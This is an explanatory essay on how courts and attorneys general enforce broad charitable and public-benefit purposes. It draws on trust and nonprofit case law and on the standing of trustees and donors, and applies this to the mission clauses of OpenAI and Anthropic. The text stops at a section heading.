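# How courts and regulators enforce broad public-benefit missions, and what the record implies for AI developers

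## Public-benefit charters and the duties they create

Many organizations legally exist to benefit the public. A hospital charity treats the sick, a museum educates its visitors, and a relief fund helps flood victims. The founders write the aim into a founding document, and the people who later run the organization have a duty to follow it. Some of these aims are narrow, and others are very broad. Two of the leading developers of artificial intelligence (AI), OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have broad aims. Both have committed in corporate documents to benefiting the public or humanity. The force of such a commitment depends on who can take directors to court when they appear to abandon it, and what a judge can do about it.

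An organization's purpose clause states what it exists to do, and appears in a corporation's charter or certificate, or in the deed of a trust. An ordinary business can state its purpose very broadly. The Delaware Code, which governs many large American companies, allows a certificate to give the purpose as "any lawful act or activity", so the directors can switch from selling shoes to selling software. A charity cannot define its purpose this broadly. In 2021 the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published a treatise on charity law that courts treat as persuasive but not binding. In the introduction, reproduced in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law, Charitable Nonprofit Organizations*, the Institute explains that charities must have purposes that benefit the public, "broadly defined", and must identify them in their organizational documents.

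OpenAI's founders incorporated it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. The certificate, included in OpenAI's *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's charity registry, states that its specific purpose is to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence" and that the resulting technology "will benefit the public". The certificate does not use the word "humanity". That word appears in the form's description of OpenAI's activities and in OpenAI's *Our structure*, which now gives the mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Anyone who wants to hold the directors to "the mission" must first determine which of these texts binds them.

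The clause in Anthropic's certificate is shorter and commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". Willison (2026), who read the copies on file in Delaware, found that the original 2021 version ended with "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Neither company's clause contains a number, a deadline or a test. OpenAI's comes closest to a concrete promise when it says the company will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", but "seek" and "when applicable" weaken that commitment considerably.

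### Three legal forms

The same purpose creates different duties in different legal forms. In a charitable trust, trustees hold property and must use it for a charitable purpose, not for named private beneficiaries. The person whose property or gift creates the trust is the settlor. A nonprofit corporation may not distribute profits to those who control it, and a charitable one must also serve a charitable purpose. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside stockholders' returns.

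| Form | Who controls the property | To whom the duties run | Who loses if managers ignore the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Charitable trust | Trustees, on the settlor's terms | The charitable purpose | The public, and the settlor whose intention fails |
| Charitable nonprofit corporation | A board of directors | The corporation, in light of its purposes | The public, and donors who gave for the purpose |
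| PBC | A board of directors, which stockholders usually elect | The stockholders and the corporation | The public, and stockholders who invested for the purpose |

A settlor who chooses a trust binds the trustees to the trust document. A donor to a charitable corporation gives the money outright, for the corporation's purposes, and accepts what the Supreme Court of Delaware, in *Oberly v. Kirby* (1991), called the "far more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". Trust law almost entirely forbids trustees to trade with the trust, while directors of a charitable corporation may go ahead with a deal in which they have a personal stake and defend it afterward by proving that it was fair.

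The corporate form is also looser about the purpose itself. American nonprofit statutes followed the law of business corporations, whose boards set the company's goals. *Mission Accountability in Charitable Corporations* (Katz, 2005) acknowledges that accountability for the mission can therefore look empty in a charity with no voting members and no donors. Such a board may be able to rewrite the purpose clause that binds it. OpenAI had donors, but under its first bylaws the directors were the corporation's only members, and only members could elect or remove directors and amend the bylaws.

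A nonprofit corporation can hold some of its property on a trust's terms, so the line between trust and corporation is less clear than the table suggests. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Charitable Trust Doctrine* quotes a California statute under which a charity that accepts contributions creates a charitable trust and must use the money as it declared it would. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor of OpenAI, relied on the idea of a charitable trust when he sued the organization. In its order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), the federal court said that a plaintiff in his position must prove that the settlor showed an intention to create a trust, that there was property to put in it, and that the purpose was charitable.

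A PBC is different because it has owners who may take its profits. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* subchapter, the board must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the certificate. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, lists the same three. The practical effect is easiest to see in a takeover. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter. In 2022 Musk offered far more for the company than its advisers thought it was worth. In Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. A public benefit charter is an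 attempt to let directors weigh such concerns against the price offered.

Directors of a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) have room to favor the public, but they owe no duty to the people who stand to benefit. Anthropic's founders believe that safety and social benefit go hand in hand with commercial success, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). While that holds, directors can easily balance the two. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. Directors would then have to weigh it against large financial interests. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion in November 2026, CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

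OpenAI now combines two of the forms. Since October 2025, its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which has the same mission. By default, the Foundation's directors must serve that mission, while the Group's directors need only weigh it against other interests. Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the Group's board.

### Why the state enforces charitable purposes

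In most of private law, the people who lose money enforce the duties. Stockholders can sue directors who waste a company's funds, and children can sue the trustee of a family trust who spends their inheritance. A charity has no stockholders, and the people it serves form a group too large and changeable for any one of them to claim a share. A charity that feeds the hungry, for example, doesn't owe a meal to any particular person. The American Law Institute, quoted in Nonprofit Law Blog's *Restatement of the Law*, concludes that because there are usually no identifiable beneficiaries to enforce the duties, they run "to the charity's purposes rather than to a specific person or persons".

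Somebody must therefore sue on the public's behalf, and in American states that is the attorney general (AG), the state's chief legal officer. The states inherited this arrangement from England, where the Crown's attorney general brought such cases before the Court of Chancery. *Nonprofit Governance and Financial Stewardship Workshop* (Sugarman, 2026), a presentation from the New York AG's office, describes the AG as the "statutory representative of the ultimate beneficiaries of charitable gifts". The Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General (2018) has said that it must protect the public's interest in the charitable assets that nonprofit corporations hold.

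A state attorney general's oversight of charities can extend to nonprofits incorporated elsewhere. In *MOU Between OpenAI and California AG re Notice of Conditions of Non-Objection* (2025), the California Attorney General claims primary responsibility for supervising charitable assets in the state, including those of out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware corporation with its operations in California, and it had to deal with the attorneys general of both states before it could restructure.

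### What directors owe, and how courts judge them

Directors of a charity have fiduciary duties, which require them to act for the organization's good and not their own. Sugarman lists three such duties. The duty of care requires directors to act in good faith and as an ordinarily prudent person would in the same position. This includes attending meetings, seeing that the organization has controls against theft, and reviewing how its senior leaders perform. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to use the organization to benefit themselves, their families or their business associates. The duty of obedience, which concerns the organization's purpose directly, requires directors to see that it follows the law, its mission and its governing documents.

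Not every state recognizes the duty of obedience. Nonprofit Law Blog's *Fiduciary Duties of a Director* explains that California's statute on charitable corporations codifies only the duties of care and loyalty. An article for the State Bar of Michigan reports that courts seldom mention obedience anymore and that its legal basis is unclear; the duty might belong under good faith, loyalty, or the ban on self-dealing.

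Some of this disagreement is about labels. The American Law Institute treats adherence to a charity's purpose as part of the duty of loyalty. Directors must do what they believe is best for the charity "in light of its purposes", and that belief must be objectively reasonable. This may even mean closing the charity and passing its assets to another with similar aims. The Supreme Court of Delaware reached a similar conclusion without using the word "obedience". It held that because a charity has a limited purpose, those in control have a "special duty" to advance its goals and protect its assets. The label still matters to a plaintiff whose only complaint is that the directors drifted from the mission. Where a court recognizes a duty of obedience, that complaint can be a sufficient basis for a claim. Elsewhere, the plaintiff may have to present the drift as carelessness or disloyalty, which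 is harder if the directors worked diligently and took nothing for themselves.

A breach is even harder to prove because of the business judgment rule, the presumption that informed, disinterested directors acting in good faith decided properly. According to Delaware's public guide to corporate law, the rule protects a decision even if it later proves unwise. The rule developed for businesses, where directors have to take risks and judges have the benefit of hindsight. Delaware's judges show charities the same restraint, declining to second-guess the wisdom of decisions that are valid on their face.

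Directors can therefore fall short of their duties and still win in court. Lawyers call what directors ought to do the standard of conduct, and the test a court uses to decide liability the standard of review. Open Casebook's *Fiduciary Duties of Directors* describes the standard of review as always the more forgiving of the two in Delaware corporate law.

### Four questions in every enforcement case

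Suppose a food bank is a nonprofit corporation whose certificate states that its purpose is to relieve hunger in the county. Donors paid for its warehouse, freezers and kitchen. The board opens a café in the kitchen to raise money, and the café does well, grows into a restaurant and takes over the warehouse. Three years later, the food bank has stopped giving out food parcels and the restaurant charges $40 for dinner. Anyone who wants a court to reverse this faces four questions: whether there is a binding duty, whether this plaintiff may sue, what standard the court uses to judge the decision, and what the court can order. An unfavorable answer to any one of them can defeat the case.

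How firm the duty is depends much on the clause's wording. Selling dinners to people who can afford them does not relieve hunger, unless the profits buy food for people who cannot. If the founders had written "to promote good food and community", the restaurant might fit. The board might also have amended the clause before it stopped the parcels, in which case the dispute would be about whether the amendment was valid and whether it applied to money donors had already given. A fundraising letter promising that every dollar buys groceries could matter as well, at least in California, where accepting the dollar creates a trust. A clause about the benefit of humanity leaves far more room for argument at this stage. Experts told Ortutay that Anthropic has wide leeway in deciding how to measure whether it benefits society.

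Standing is the legal right to bring a particular claim before a court. The families who lost their parcels have suffered most, but they may well lack standing, because the law treats them as members of the public whom the AG represents. The AG can sue, and so can a few people close to the charity. The modern rule for charitable trusts, which the court quoted in *Musk v. Altman*, gives standing to trustees, settlors and anyone else with a "special interest", meaning a connection close enough for a court to let a private person enforce the purpose. Under rules of this kind, a director who voted against the restaurant has a fair chance of having standing, and the donor who paid for the freezers has a more debatable one. If the food bank were a Delaware PBC, only stockholders with a large enough holding could sue to enforce the balance.

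If a plaintiff with standing sues, the court still has to decide how closely to review the directors' decision. If the directors studied the plan, expected the restaurant's profits to feed more people than the parcels did, and earned nothing from it, the business judgment rule probably protects them even though they were wrong. If the chair's daughter owns the company that runs the restaurant, the rule's presumption in their favor falls away, and the directors may have to prove that the deal was fair to the food bank. Even without a conflict of interest, Delaware's rule for charitable corporations places any action that poses a "palpable and identifiable threat" to the charitable goals outside the corporation's powers. Directors therefore have wide discretion over how to relieve hunger but very little over whether to do it, and a broader purpose would leave more decisions to their discretion.

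If the plaintiff wins on all of this, the court must still choose a remedy. It may remove directors, cancel the lease to the daughter's company, or make the directors repay what the charity lost. Any repayment goes to the food bank, not to the families who went three years without parcels. The court could also order the food bank to resume the parcels, and could easily check compliance by counting them. An order to benefit humanity would be much harder to enforce, because the judge would first have to decide which acts it required.

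## How courts give content to a broad purpose

English and American judges have interpreted vague charitable purposes for more than two hundred years. They first ask whether the wording is clear enough to enforce. If it is, they look in the purpose clause or the charity's history for something specific enough to compare with what the directors did.

### When vagueness defeats a gift

In 1801 an Englishwoman named Ann Cracherade made a will that left most of her property to the Bishop of Durham. After paying her debts and some legacies, he was to spend the rest on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. The bishop told the court that he wanted nothing for himself. Her next of kin claimed the money, arguing that no court could tell what the gift was for. In *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* (1804), the judge, Sir William Grant, agreed, and the gift failed.

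The word "liberality" was a large part of why the gift failed. The family's lawyers told the High Court of Chancery that "benevolence" might mean charity, but that liberality could include paying for a public exhibition of pictures, and in ancient times had included fights between gladiators and wild beasts. Grant held that the words covered more than charity, so the bishop could have spent the whole sum on non-charitable purposes.

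Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, upheld the decision in 1805, reasoning that a court must be able to control a trust. A judge must be able to correct a trustee who misuses the money, and to carry out the trust if the trustee dies. The judge can do neither without knowing what the money is for. A private trust usually makes this clear by naming people. If the money is left "to my nieces in equal shares," a judge knows who should get it and how much, and the nieces have a reason to sue.

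Charitable gifts do not need this precision. Grant accepted as settled law that a gift for a charitable purpose, "however general", does not fail for uncertainty. If Cracherade had written "charity" instead of "benevolence and liberality", the gift would have survived even if it gave the bishop just as much choice. The bishop's lawyers cited an older case of money left to the poor in general. Nobody could share it among all the poor in the kingdom, so the court used it to maintain forty poor boys at Christ's Hospital, a charity school.

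The exemption works because "charity" has a legal meaning. Grant took that meaning from the preamble to a statute of 1601, which lists purposes ranging from relief of the poor to the repair of bridges, and he included purposes that resemble those listed. A Texas court wrote that "charitable purpose" has "a definite ascertainable meaning in law" (reprinted in CALI's casebook chapter *Creation and Modification of Charitable Trusts*). The category is very wide, but a judge can usually tell whether a use of money falls within it. The court can supply missing details, as it did for the forty boys, and the AG can sue in place of the nieces.

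American law follows the same approach. The charitable purposes listed in § 28 of the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, the American Law Institute's treatise on trust law, include education and a catch-all category for anything else that is "beneficial to the community", as the court noted in *Musk v. Altman*. The treatise offers "no fixed standard" for what benefits a community, because a community's interests change with time and place. The person creating the trust need not choose a specific charitable purpose. A charity that exists to develop technology for the public's benefit is therefore unlikely to fail for vagueness alone.

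Donors who give in general terms do lose some control over how their money is used, however. Under the Restatement's commentary, a gift to an institution for a specific purpose creates a separate trust, while a gift for its general purposes does not. Suppose two people each give a hospital charity $1 million, one "for your work" and the other "for medical research". The hospital can spend the first gift on nurses or a new roof, but it must spend the second on research. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts* confirms that the AG can sue if it does not. In *Musk v. Altman*, the court left for trial which kind of gift Elon Musk had made to OpenAI.

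The first donor still has some protection, because the hospital must follow the purpose clause in its articles of incorporation. In California, accepting a gift creates a trust, so a charitable corporation holds everything it owns for the purposes in its articles, even if the donors attached no conditions. How much this protects the donor depends largely on how judges read the articles.

### What judges read besides the clause

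Judges start with the charter, but they often consider evidence well beyond it. The California Court of Appeal's *Brown v. Memorial Nat. Home Foundation* (1958) concerned the American Gold Star Mothers, an association of women whose children had died in military service. In 1947 its convention voted to set up a home for needy members. The president, Eleanor Boyd, formed a separate corporation, the Foundation, for this purpose. Its articles dedicated its funds to "distressed and needy members in good standing" of the association. Six months later, without telling the association, Boyd had the articles amended to remove any mention of the association's members. She kept raising money from local chapters for what she called "your home".

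The Foundation also acquired a federal housing project with about 1,000 homes. It paid about $138,000 for property that its own appraiser valued at $2.7 million. The sale was allowed under a law that Congress had passed to help parents of people who died serving in World War II.

The court decided that the Foundation held its property on two trusts. The first was for needy members of the association, as the original articles provided, and the convention's resolution and Boyd's appeals for money supported that reading. The second covered the housing project and was for needy parents of those who died in World War II, because of the terms on which the government had transferred it. The court gave the later amendments no effect because it thought it "obvious" that a trustee could not change a trust by rewriting its own charter. It also upheld the Foundation's removal as trustee.

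Appeals for money do not always restrict a charity in this way. In *The Legal Framework for Restricted Gifts*, Brody (2004) explains that a charity can restrict a gift through the way it asks for it, but she also describes a 1961 case about the March of Dimes campaign against polio. A federal appeals court held that the campaign's publicity did not stop the charity from changing its plans, at least while polio patients in the county concerned were getting adequate care. The two decisions are compatible because Boyd had promised a particular home to a particular group, while the March of Dimes had asked the general public to support a cause.

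A charity's long practice is relevant to some legal questions but not others. In *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a dispute over a tax exemption, the Supreme Court of California called the charity's past and present use of its property "wholly immaterial" because the exemption depended on whether the articles would ever let the assets go to a purpose that did not qualify. A court has more reason to consider past practice when trying to work out a charity's main purpose, but even then practice cannot override clear words. In *Brown*, the court quoted with approval a Texas ruling that "no length of diversion" from a charitable trust's plain terms prevents a return to them.

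### Queen of Angels: a hospital charity without a hospital

Queen of Angels Hospital was a Catholic nonprofit corporation that had run a hospital in Los Angeles since 1927. It was already in financial difficulty when its board began looking for a tenant. In 1971 the board leased the hospital to a company, W.D.C. Services, for 25 years, at a rent of at least $800,000 a year at first and $1 million a year later. The charity kept its outpatient clinic and planned to spend much of the rent on new clinics that would treat poor people in east and south central Los Angeles for free. It asked a court to confirm that the lease was valid. The attorney general objected that the charity held its assets mainly to run a hospital, and both sides accepted that a clinic is not equivalent to a hospital.

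The articles gave the charity several purposes: to "operate a hospital in the City of Los Angeles" and provide "medical and surgical treatment of every kind and character"; to perform "acts of Christian charity particularly among the sick and ailing"; and to educate nurses and medical students. Another clause directed that revenue from "said hospital" go toward improving it or expanding the charity's other work.

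The charity had a respectable case on those words, because clinics provide medical treatment and free care for the poor is an obvious example of Christian charity. The trial judge upheld the lease, but the California Court of Appeal reversed that ruling in *Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (1977). The appeal court agreed that the charity could run clinics and spend some of its assets on them, but held that it could not "cease to perform the primary purpose for which it was organized".

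The articles did not call any purpose primary, so the court had to infer which one was. It began with the corporation's name, which described a hospital. It then noted that the other purposes seemed to depend on there being a hospital, since nurses trained there and the revenue clause was written as if it would keep earning money. The articles never mentioned clinics. A catch-all clause let the corporation do whatever was useful to its purposes, but the court read that clause in light of the specific provisions that preceded it.

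The charity's history supported the same conclusion. It had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, and its existing clinic had operated inside the hospital and used the hospital's resources. The charity had told the state tax authority that it was in the "business of running a hospital", and had asked the public for donations on that basis.

The judges declined to compare the merits of hospitals and clinics. They assumed the clinics would be a good use of the money but thought this irrelevant if the articles did not authorize the change. They relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (1964), in which the Supreme Court of California had allowed a challenge to an osteopathic college's plan to become a conventional medical school. The Queen of Angels articles also named other charities that would take over the assets if the board abandoned its work, so the board could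 keep the assets only by continuing to run a hospital.

It is not clear that the lease would have harmed anyone. The tenant was in the hospital business, so the building would presumably have stayed a hospital, and poor patients elsewhere in the city would have gained free clinics. The court protected the purpose that the founders had written down, even though the board may well have found a better one, and it didn't ask whether any patient would suffer.

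### Hahnemann: new purposes and old gifts

The Queen of Angels board tried to change what the charity did without first changing its articles, but Hahnemann Hospital in Massachusetts changed its articles as well. Hahnemann began in 1892 as a charity for "the establishment and maintenance of a hospital" that practiced homeopathy, which treats illness with tiny doses of substances that cause similar symptoms in large doses. In 1932, Mary Ida Converse created a trust to support the charity, and the trust paid for its first building, which opened around 1940. The hospital's by-laws later permitted orthodox medicine too.

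In 1984 the board authorized the sale of the hospital's assets to a for-profit company. The board planned to turn the charity into a grant-maker, and in September 1985 it rewrote the charity's purposes to match. The charity could now support one or more hospitals, support convalescent homes, and take part in "any activity that promotes the health of the general public".

In *Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), the attorney general argued that a charity could amend its purposes only in ways that furthered its "dominant charitable purpose", since donors had given their money for that. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court declined to add this limit to the state's statute, which let two-thirds of a charity's members adopt any purpose that a new charity could have adopted. At Hahnemann, the members and the trustees were the same people, so the board could in effect rewrite its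 own mandate. The court told the attorney general to take the problem to the legislature. Without the amendment, the charity would also have had to dissolve, because the sale would have left what the court called "an empty shell", unable to do the one thing its articles allowed.

The board could not spend money the charity had already received on general public health. Converse's trust allowed its income to go to other hospitals or to convalescent homes, but only if the charity first decided that running its own hospital was "unwise or impracticable", and it did not cover public health in general. The hospital's by-laws incorporated these terms and included a promise never to contradict them, which the court treated as a promise to every donor. The restriction therefore applied to sale proceeds that came from Converse's trust and from unrestricted gifts made before the amendment of September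 18, 1985. The board could spend later gifts on the new purpose if that purpose was otherwise valid.

Most charities have no by-law like Hahnemann's, and the court stressed the "unique, intertwined relationship" between the hospital and the trust. It also warned more broadly that if boards could free old gifts simply by amending their charities' purposes, they would have "unfettered discretion" over money the public had given for something else. The court agreed with the Attorney General that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection. But these comments were not part of the decision, so a Massachusetts charity without such a by-law could still argue that the statute lets it spend old gifts on new purposes.

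California's courts are stricter about this. In 1948, the members of the Los Angeles County Pioneer Society decided to dissolve it and share out its assets, which fetched about $95,000. According to the later opinion in *Brown*, the Supreme Court of California held that an amendment contradicting the trusts in the society's original articles had no effect.

In response to *Hahnemann*, Massachusetts now requires a charity to notify the attorney general at least thirty days before it sells substantially all its property and materially changes its activities, according to state guidelines. This gives the attorney general time to object before the sale.

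### Changes of activity and abstract goals

The central fact in both hospital cases, that the charity was going to stop running a hospital, was easy to check. No judge had to measure how much good the hospital did. If the Queen of Angels board had kept the hospital open but let its standards slip, or had closed half the wards to pay for clinics, the court's reasoning would have been much less useful to the attorney general, because the court accepted that some of the charity's assets could go to other work. It did not say how small the hospital could become before the charity had abandoned it.

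Courts sometimes criticize a charity for pursuing its purpose badly. In *Brown*, the Foundation had 994 homes to rent but housed only 20 to 30 Gold Star parents, while about 300 Navy families lived there at the same rent. The court treated this as evidence that Boyd was unfit to manage the property. It could do so because the trust was for an identifiable group, and anyone could count how many of them had a home. The Foundation had also openly denied that it owed the association's members anything, which made its removal much easier to justify.

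The last of Hahnemann's new purposes, promoting "the health of the general public", would be far harder to enforce. A board could fund a hospital one year, gyms the next and vaccine research after that, and still be within that purpose. The court could restrict the use of older gifts only because donors had made them on narrower terms. If a charity's purpose has been that broad since its founding, there may be no narrower terms for a court to enforce.

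OpenAI's original certificate contains both kinds of language. A judge could find out whether the nonprofit still funds AI research and examine whether it is "organized for the private gain of any person", which the certificate forbids. Well-informed people disagree about whether its technology "will benefit the public", which is a much harder question. The reasoning in *Queen of Angels* could even work against caution. If OpenAI's board stopped AI development because it judged that safest for the public, it would be giving up the activity named in its certificate, much as the hospital's board did. A board that kept developing AI recklessly would be harder to challenge on this ground. A court might well give more weight to the words about public benefit, but it would have to interpret them first.

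Some people argue that courts should leave broad clauses alone because founders use broad words to give later boards a choice. Brody argues that those who run a charity must be trusted to use their judgment, within their duties, since the public's interest in a gift changes over time. Hahnemann's history supports her view. A clause that tied the hospital permanently to homeopathy would have served patients badly. Converse foresaw this, and her trust let the charity depart from strict homeopathy if medical practice changed. A founder who cannot predict what the public will need in fifty years has good reason to leave the details to later boards.

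This is a good argument against inferring a narrow purpose from practice alone. A board should not lose the power to try a new program because it ran another successfully for forty years. The argument is less persuasive against *Queen of Angels*, where the founders had specified a hospital. If they had written "to care for the sick poor of Los Angeles", the clinics would have fit easily. Founders who want to limit a later board can name an activity and say who gets the assets if the board gives it up, as the Queen of Angels articles did.

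## Who may sue to enforce a charitable purpose

In both hospital cases, the attorney general opposed the board's plan in court. Patients, nurses and donors may have cared just as much about the hospitals, but the law lets few private people bring such a case. Who can sue varies by state, and judges have disagreed most about whether donors can.

### The attorney general's powers

California's main statute on the subject, the Supervision of Trustees and Fundraisers for Charitable Purposes Act, gives the attorney general (AG) "primary responsibility" for supervising charitable trusts, ensuring that charities follow their trusts and articles of incorporation, and protecting their assets (*California Government Code § 12598*). The AG may investigate a charity's transactions and relationships (*§ 12588*) and go to court to make it comply (*§ 12591*).

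The AG can also suspend or revoke the registration of a charity that violates the Act without going to court. In a court case, the AG can recover the reasonable cost of lawyers, auditors and experts from the defendants. The judge divides these costs between the charity and the individuals involved, so a charity may end up paying for its directors' misconduct. If the AG's suit was frivolous or in bad faith, the judge may award the charity its costs.

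"Primary" responsibility doesn't exclude other plaintiffs, but California was slow to let them sue. In *Turner v. Victoria*, Chief Justice Guerrero (2023) traced the state's rules to a 1931 statute that let only the AG sue. California's *Corporations Code section 5142* now also allows suits over a breach of charitable trust by the charity itself, its officers, its directors, and members acting in its name. Anyone with a contractual or property interest in the assets can sue too, including someone with a right to get them back if the charity breaks its terms. The AG can also give someone else, called a relator, permission to sue.

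### Holt: trustees against their own board

Three trustees of a medical college were the first people in California, other than the attorney general, to win the right to sue to enforce a charitable purpose. Their school, the College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons, had trained osteopaths since 1914. Osteopaths held the same unlimited license as other physicians, but their training emphasized the muscles and bones, treatment by hand, and the body's ability to heal itself. For decades the college had raised money from the public and the profession on the understanding that it taught osteopathy.

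In 1961 the college's board agreed to help end the distinction between osteopaths and other doctors in California, under a deal between the state's medical and osteopathic associations. The board dropped "osteopathic" from the college's name, renamed it the California College of Medicine, and applied for accreditation as a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the other 23. They argued that the college held more than $1.5 million in assets for teaching osteopathy and could not use them for anything else.

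The attorney general sided with the majority. His office had reviewed the changes and concluded that they "would not be detrimental to the public interest". It had not given the three trustees permission to sue, and it argued that nobody could sue without its permission. The trial judge dismissed the case.

The Supreme Court of California reversed that decision in 1964. Justice Roger Traynor accepted that charities need protection from harassing lawsuits, but saw little danger of harassment from trustees, who are few in number and already responsible for running the charity. They are also the most likely to notice that something is wrong. An AG may never hear about it, or may be too busy to act unless the harm to the public is serious. Traynor added that one trustee of a private family trust can sue another, even though the family could sue for itself. A charity's beneficiaries usually cannot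 sue, so there is more reason to let its trustees do so.

The majority tried to distinguish charitable corporations from charitable trusts, reasoning that the corporation owned the college's property and so its board members were something like employees rather than true trustees. Traynor thought this made no difference, since the board members still controlled the assets and owed fiduciary duties. The public would also still be represented, because the attorney general would have to be a party to any such case.

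The AG's own pleading strengthened the argument for letting other people sue. In it, he said he did not know whether the board was diverting assets from their purpose, but concluded that the changes needed no legal action. His test was whether the public would suffer, which Traynor called "clearly incorrect". The college had to use its assets for the purposes for which it had received them, not for some other public good. An AG who applies only that test can therefore approve a plan that breaks the trust.

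The three trustees had won only the right to a hearing. The college's articles allowed it to teach every branch of learning about "health maintenance", and the majority maintained that the two kinds of medicine barely differed. A trial would have to determine whether the new curriculum would abandon osteopathy. Justice Marshall McComb, dissenting, would have ended the case. He noted that the statute required the attorney general to act and mentioned nobody else, and that an appeal court had read it that way in 1954 and the legislature had not objected. He had a fair point about precedent, but a 1978 law later gave directors an express right to sue.

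### When the board removes the plaintiff

A board can respond to a lawsuit from one of its own directors by not re-electing that director. Debra Turner sat on the board of a foundation created by her late partner, the philanthropist Conrad Prebys. The foundation was also to receive whatever remained in his separate trust after other gifts were made. Prebys had cut his son out of the trust, and the son was preparing to challenge this. Turner was the only director who opposed settling with him, and the settlement cost the trust $15 million, including taxes. She sued the other four directors in May 2017. At the board's elections that November, the four nominated one another and nobody nominated her.

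Two courts held that Turner's case ended when she lost her seat. They compared her to a stockholder, who generally has to keep the shares to continue a lawsuit on a company's behalf. The Supreme Court of California disagreed. Guerrero explained that the rule would let directors accused of wrongdoing end a case by voting out the person who brought it. The comparison with stockholders was also weak, because a stockholder who sells the shares no longer gains if the company wins, whereas most charity directors are unpaid volunteers who never stood to gain.

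The ruling protects directors who sue before they lose their seats. The American Law Institute's treatise on charities would also let some former directors start a case, if they lost their positions because they had tried to address the harm. Neither rule helps when the whole board agrees on a change of direction, which may well happen because charity boards are usually small and choose their own successors. Someone outside the board then has to object.

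### Donors

The donor is often the outsider with the strongest interest in enforcing the terms of a charitable gift, but under the traditional rule, a donor who has completed a gift has no more right to enforce its terms than a stranger. The Supreme Court of Connecticut applied this rule in *Carl J. Herzog Foundation, Inc. v. University of Bridgeport* (1997). The foundation had given the university $250,000 in matching grants for scholarships for disadvantaged students in medical fields. The university spent the grants on nursing students until it closed its nursing school in 1991. The foundation, which learned of the closure five months later, alleged that the university had mixed the scholarship money with its general funds and spent it. It asked the court to make the university restore the fund or transfer it to a local foundation that would honor the terms.

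The court held that a donor could sue only if it had expressly reserved some right over the gift, such as a right to take it back or redirect it. Otherwise, enforcement was up to the attorney general. The court did not decide whether the university had misspent the money. The foundation relied on a state law that let a charity drop a restriction if the donor agreed in writing. A lower court had thought it odd to require a donor's consent but give the donor no remedy when a charity didn't ask for it. The supreme court followed the drafters of the model law that Connecticut had copied, who had written that the donor "has no right to enforce the restriction".

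The drafters had two reasons. They did not want a restriction to put the donor's tax deduction at risk, since donors can deduct a gift only if they give up control of it. They also wanted to help universities escape outdated conditions, and the court thought donor lawsuits would get in the way. The tax argument seems weaker. The Herzog Foundation was not asking for its money back, and a donor who makes a charity keep its promise gets no private use of the gift. But the rule has lasted, and two years later the Connecticut Appellate Court treated it as controlling in *Russell v. Yale University* (1999), a case that did not depend on the same statute.

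A New York court ruled more favorably for a donor's family in 2001. In 1971, R. Brinkley Smithers, a recovered alcoholic, had promised St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center $10 million for an alcoholism treatment center. According to Casebriefsco's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, his letter required his approval for "detailed project plans and staff appointments". The hospital agreed to provide rehabilitation in a separate building, away from the hospital setting.

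Years later, accountants working for his widow, Adele Smithers, found that the hospital had been misusing the money. According to Quimbee's *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, she told the AG, who discovered that the hospital had moved gift money into its general fund as "loans" and made it return the money. The hospital still planned to sell the center's building. The AG thought the terms of the gift allowed this, and settled for a promise that $1 million of the proceeds would go to the center. Adele Smithers then sued the hospital and the AG on behalf of her husband's estate. The trial court dismissed her case, but Justice Ellerin, in *Smithers v. St. Luke's-Roosevelt Hospital Center*, held that the estate had standing "in the circumstances here present".

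The New York AG had investigated, recovered money and negotiated a settlement, but the donor's family still thought he had conceded too much. The argument for donor standing therefore rests only partly on AGs' lack of staff. An AG and a donor can also read the same gift letter differently, and if only the AG may sue, no court will decide which reading is right.

The donor in the third case had written a much more careful agreement. In 2000 the L.B. Research and Education Foundation gave $1 million for a chair in heart and chest surgery at UCLA's medical school. The holder had to be a trained cardiac surgeon with a strong research record. If UCLA did not meet the terms, the money would go to the University of California's medical school in San Francisco for the same purpose. The foundation sued in 2003, alleging among other things that UCLA had chosen an unqualified person over objections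 from both the foundation and the attorney general. UCLA replied that only the attorney general could sue.

In *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* (2005), Justice Vogel ruled for the donor on two grounds. First, the agreement, as the donor described it, was a contract with a condition attached, and a party to a contract can sue on it. Second, the donor could sue even if it had created a charitable trust, because the attorney general's power did not exclude the donor "in this type of case". As in *Holt*, the appeal came before any trial, so the court took the donor's account as true.

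The three decisions conflict less than their results suggest, because the donors had reserved different rights. The Herzog Foundation had reserved none, Smithers had kept a say over plans and staff, and L.B. Research had named another recipient in case UCLA failed to meet the terms. Even the Connecticut court might have let L.B. Research sue, since it made an exception for donors who reserve a right to redirect the gift. The main disagreement is over Vogel's second ground, which would help donors who had reserved much less. A donor who wants to be sure that a court will hear its case should put the right to sue in the gift agreement and name another charity to receive the money if the first one breaks the terms.

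### The Restatement's change of mind

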